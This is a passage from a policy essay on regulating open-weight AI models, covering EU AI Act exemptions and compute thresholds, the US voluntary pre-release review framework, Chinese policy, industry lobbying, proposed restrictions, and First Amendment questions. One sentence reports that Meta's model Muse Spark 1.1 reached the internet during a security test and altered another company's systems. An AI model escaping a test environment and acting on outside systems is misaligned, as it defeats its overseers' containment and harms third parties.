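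| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To get the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute it. The developer also can't monetise the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, monetising includes charging for commercial use and collecting users' personal data for anything but security. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 would probably qualify. Kimi K3's licence probably wouldn't, because anyone who sells access needs a commercial agreement. GLM-5.3's is harder to judge, because it requires the largest cloud companies to pass a security review but doesn't mention a fee.

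No licence exempts a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The larger version of the Swiss model Apertus falls below this threshold, at about 6.3 × 10²⁴ by the usual rule of thumb (six times the parameters times the training tokens). Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. By the same rule, it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Apertus received.

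The computing threshold will sometimes misclassify models. A distilled model can learn a great deal from a stronger one with comparatively little computing, so it could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model individually, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones.

### When does a modifier take on a provider's duties?

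Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the larger Apertus, that would mean training on about 5 trillion more tokens. AI Singapore's continued pretraining of its largest SEA-LION model used 33.5 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the number used to train Apertus. Anyone who crosses the threshold has to document only their own changes. The guidelines that set the threshold aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

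This helps hospitals and language projects, which could never manage the paperwork required of a frontier developer. But the threshold measures how much computing a modification uses, not how dangerous it is. Removing a model's safeguards may take only tens of dollars' worth of computing, so a person who does it and posts the result will almost never count as a provider. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because a hospital's harmless fine-tuning can use more computing than an attacker's. A rule aimed at people who publish models with the safeguards deliberately removed would better distinguish attackers from hospitals, although attackers could still post their models anonymously.

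### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the duties of general-purpose model providers. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

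The reworded Article 25 also matters for open weights. It requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model for it. It exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. A company that uses a downloaded model to build software for sorting job applications would therefore appear to need an agreement with a developer that may not know the company exists. The rules for this kind of high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, which leaves time to clarify the point.

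The amendments also ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or non-consensual, realistic intimate images of identifiable people. The ban is now in Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. It covers systems built for this purpose, and systems that foreseeably produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack reasonable safeguards. Which safeguards count as reasonable can depend on how the developer released the system, including as open source. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to create such material.

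The ban treats open and closed systems alike, so it would cover a service like Grok as well as a downloadable model built to undress people. General image models are a harder case because anyone with a good home computer can quickly adapt one to a particular person, and courts may have to decide whether that is a "significant" modification.

### How the United States left open models out

The US government's first policy on open-weight models was to hold off on restricting them. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out later. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

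In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put export controls on the weights of certain closed models but exempted published weights, as *The Open Weight Paradox* describes. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

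Officials presented the Trump administration's AI framework to companies on 4 August but didn't publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies review these models. During the review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it.

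The Trump administration's voluntary AI framework exempts open models. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering including them. Even if they were included, a voluntary American framework would do little to constrain Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

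The exemption also has odd results for American models. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that it makes no sense for this plan to exempt the new version from the same testing. The argument is persuasive, because mistakes are harder to correct once the weights are public.

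### Does the framework amount to licensing?

No law or order requires developers to have a model reviewed before release. But ten days after signing the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that month that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval system. It cited Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which OpenAI at first offered only to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

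Others were more positive about the order itself. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026), Kristian Stout welcomed the rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that classified tests could still turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) pointed out that the order creates a government test of when a model becomes dangerous, which a workable mandatory system would need.

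For the largest closed developers, the critics have the better case. A company that has seen the government shut down a competitor's best product can hardly treat the next request as optional. It also lacks the usual protections of a licensing system, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with foreign governments. Just Security raises the possibility that access to a model could stay limited indefinitely to the government and a few "trusted partners". These concerns don't apply to open-weight developers, who can still publish without a review.

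Congress could replace the framework with a law. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes one bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems.

### Openness and control in China

In his July speech in Shanghai, President Xi listed openness as the first of four principles for AI and security as the second. Webster warns against reading the speech as an unconditional endorsement of open weights. Xi's phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed. China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, also commits the state to treating development and security as equally important.

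China's strictest rules apply to AI services hosted inside the country, where the authorities require censorship and monitoring. Developers have been much freer to publish model weights. Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster infers that officials considered the risks acceptable. The export controls proposed in October would add rules that apply when a model crosses the border.

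Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to close its models, since people in China have to identify themselves to use the large online platforms, and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason.

### The July dispute and who profits

In July 2026 the American government threatened to restrict Chinese AI companies, including by putting them on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. Listing a lab would effectively have stopped American companies from using its models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were also "on the table".

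On 24 July, NVIDIA and many other companies responded with an open letter on American AI leadership, which Microsoft hosts. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper and increase competition. They admit that developers lose control of published weights, but say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, give researchers more access to computing, and avoid "premature restrictions".

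Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply stating that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that harmless open models are a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He instead wants tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

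Everyone in this dispute has money at stake:

| Party | Public position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against blanket bans | Sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and loses sales to chip controls |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Google | Signed the letter | Rent out servers that run open models, and sell closed ones too |
| Hugging Face, Together AI and other specialist hosts | Signed the letter | Depend on a supply of open models |
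| OpenAI | Signed the letter | Sells closed models, but has also published gpt-oss |
| Anthropic | Against a ban, for tests and chip controls | Sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones |

OpenAI's signature is surprising, because two days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the company as sharing Anthropic's concerns. The same article reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, thinks stricter scrutiny of open models could let the largest companies write rules that keep out competitors. Uren also cites an anonymous source close to the administration who claimed that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban every few months. The source named no company, but if they meant Anthropic, the claim conflicts with Anthropic's account.

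Anthropic, which reached a valuation of $965 billion in May according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), has a large business to protect. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* finds Anthropic's complaint about distillation hard to reconcile with the lawsuits the industry has faced for training on allegedly pirated books. But Amodei rejected the ban, the measure that would have most directly protected Anthropic from Chinese competition.

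The letter and Amodei disagree mainly about when to act. The letter calls for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for many kinds of misuse, where the damage is limited and defenders can recover, but it is a poor rule for pandemics. Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years. Nobody has shown that today's open models can do this, but a test could detect the ability before a model is released, whereas a rule that waits for demonstrated harm would take effect only after the harm had occurred.

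### Whom can each proposal reach?

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether a given restriction controls a capability or only who can easily get it. The answer depends mostly on where the model's developer and hosts are located.

| Proposal | Whom it can reach | Copies abroad | Small developers and researchers | Equally capable closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese open models | American companies and hosts | Stay in use | Lose cheap, adaptable models | Not covered if American |
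| Mandatory tests before release | Developers who need access to the market | Published copies stay in use | Little cost if weaker models are exempt | Covered |
| Duties on hosts | Download sites and cloud companies under the country's laws | Stay on private machines and foreign servers | Small hosts pay for checks, and users lose anonymity | Covered if the duties are the same |
| Chip controls | Chip sellers, and through them foreign developers | Existing copies stay in use, later models may be weaker | Researchers in restricted countries lose computing | Covered |
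| Antitrust safe harbour | American labs that want the protection | Stay in use, but face new competition | Gain free models | Labs' closed models stay outside the tests |

A ban is the worst option because it would have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, while a criminal gang would have kept its copy. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban to America's tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It says the tariffs raised prices at home while Chinese makers expanded abroad.

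Mandatory tests are more promising because they treat open and closed models alike. The usual objection is that testing an open model is pointless, since people can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, but this is a weak answer because a closed model's host can still ban the user. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

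MacCarthy would ban any model that fails its test and enforce the ban through sites like Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. Determined users would still find copies, but most people and businesses wouldn't look for them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on models, also says that companies providing access are often well placed to prevent misuse. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check every customer, which would destroy the openness that makes the models useful. Checking people who rent large amounts of computing power would damage that openness less than checking everyone who downloads a model.

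Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls work only at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy proposes making tests a condition of entering the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to comply. MacCarthy and Amodei think the United States and China could cooperate on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. Without China's participation, American tests would have little effect on most of the leading open models.

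Chip controls take effect before a developer trains a model. Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. But the controls can't recall a published model, and they do nothing about dangerous models trained in America. They may also encourage open releases, since companies short of chips have more reason to let other people run their models.

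Other proposals try to replace Chinese models instead of restricting them. American labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this protection only to labs that publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. The schedule would help companies plan, but could also pressure testers to approve a doubtful model on time. Hedlin suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and prefer such models in its purchasing. Closed labs could also sell open developers the right to distil their models. These ideas would make safer models more attractive, but wouldn't stop anyone from using a dangerous one.

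### Are model weights speech?

The US First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* (1999) that source code was protected speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

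A developer could argue that weights deserve the same First Amendment protection as source code, since researchers publish them to share their results. The government could reply that programmers read source code to understand ideas, whereas nobody can read billions of weights, which work more like a machine than a text. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unresolved but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

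The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to defend a ban, and get a prompt ruling from a judge. A licensing system for weights could follow the same pattern, with published criteria and a deadline for each test. The present framework limits the review to 30 days, but its criteria are secret, so extending it to open weights in its current form would invite a lawsuit. Chip controls would probably be easier to defend, because they restrict hardware sales and don't require anyone to ask permission to publish.
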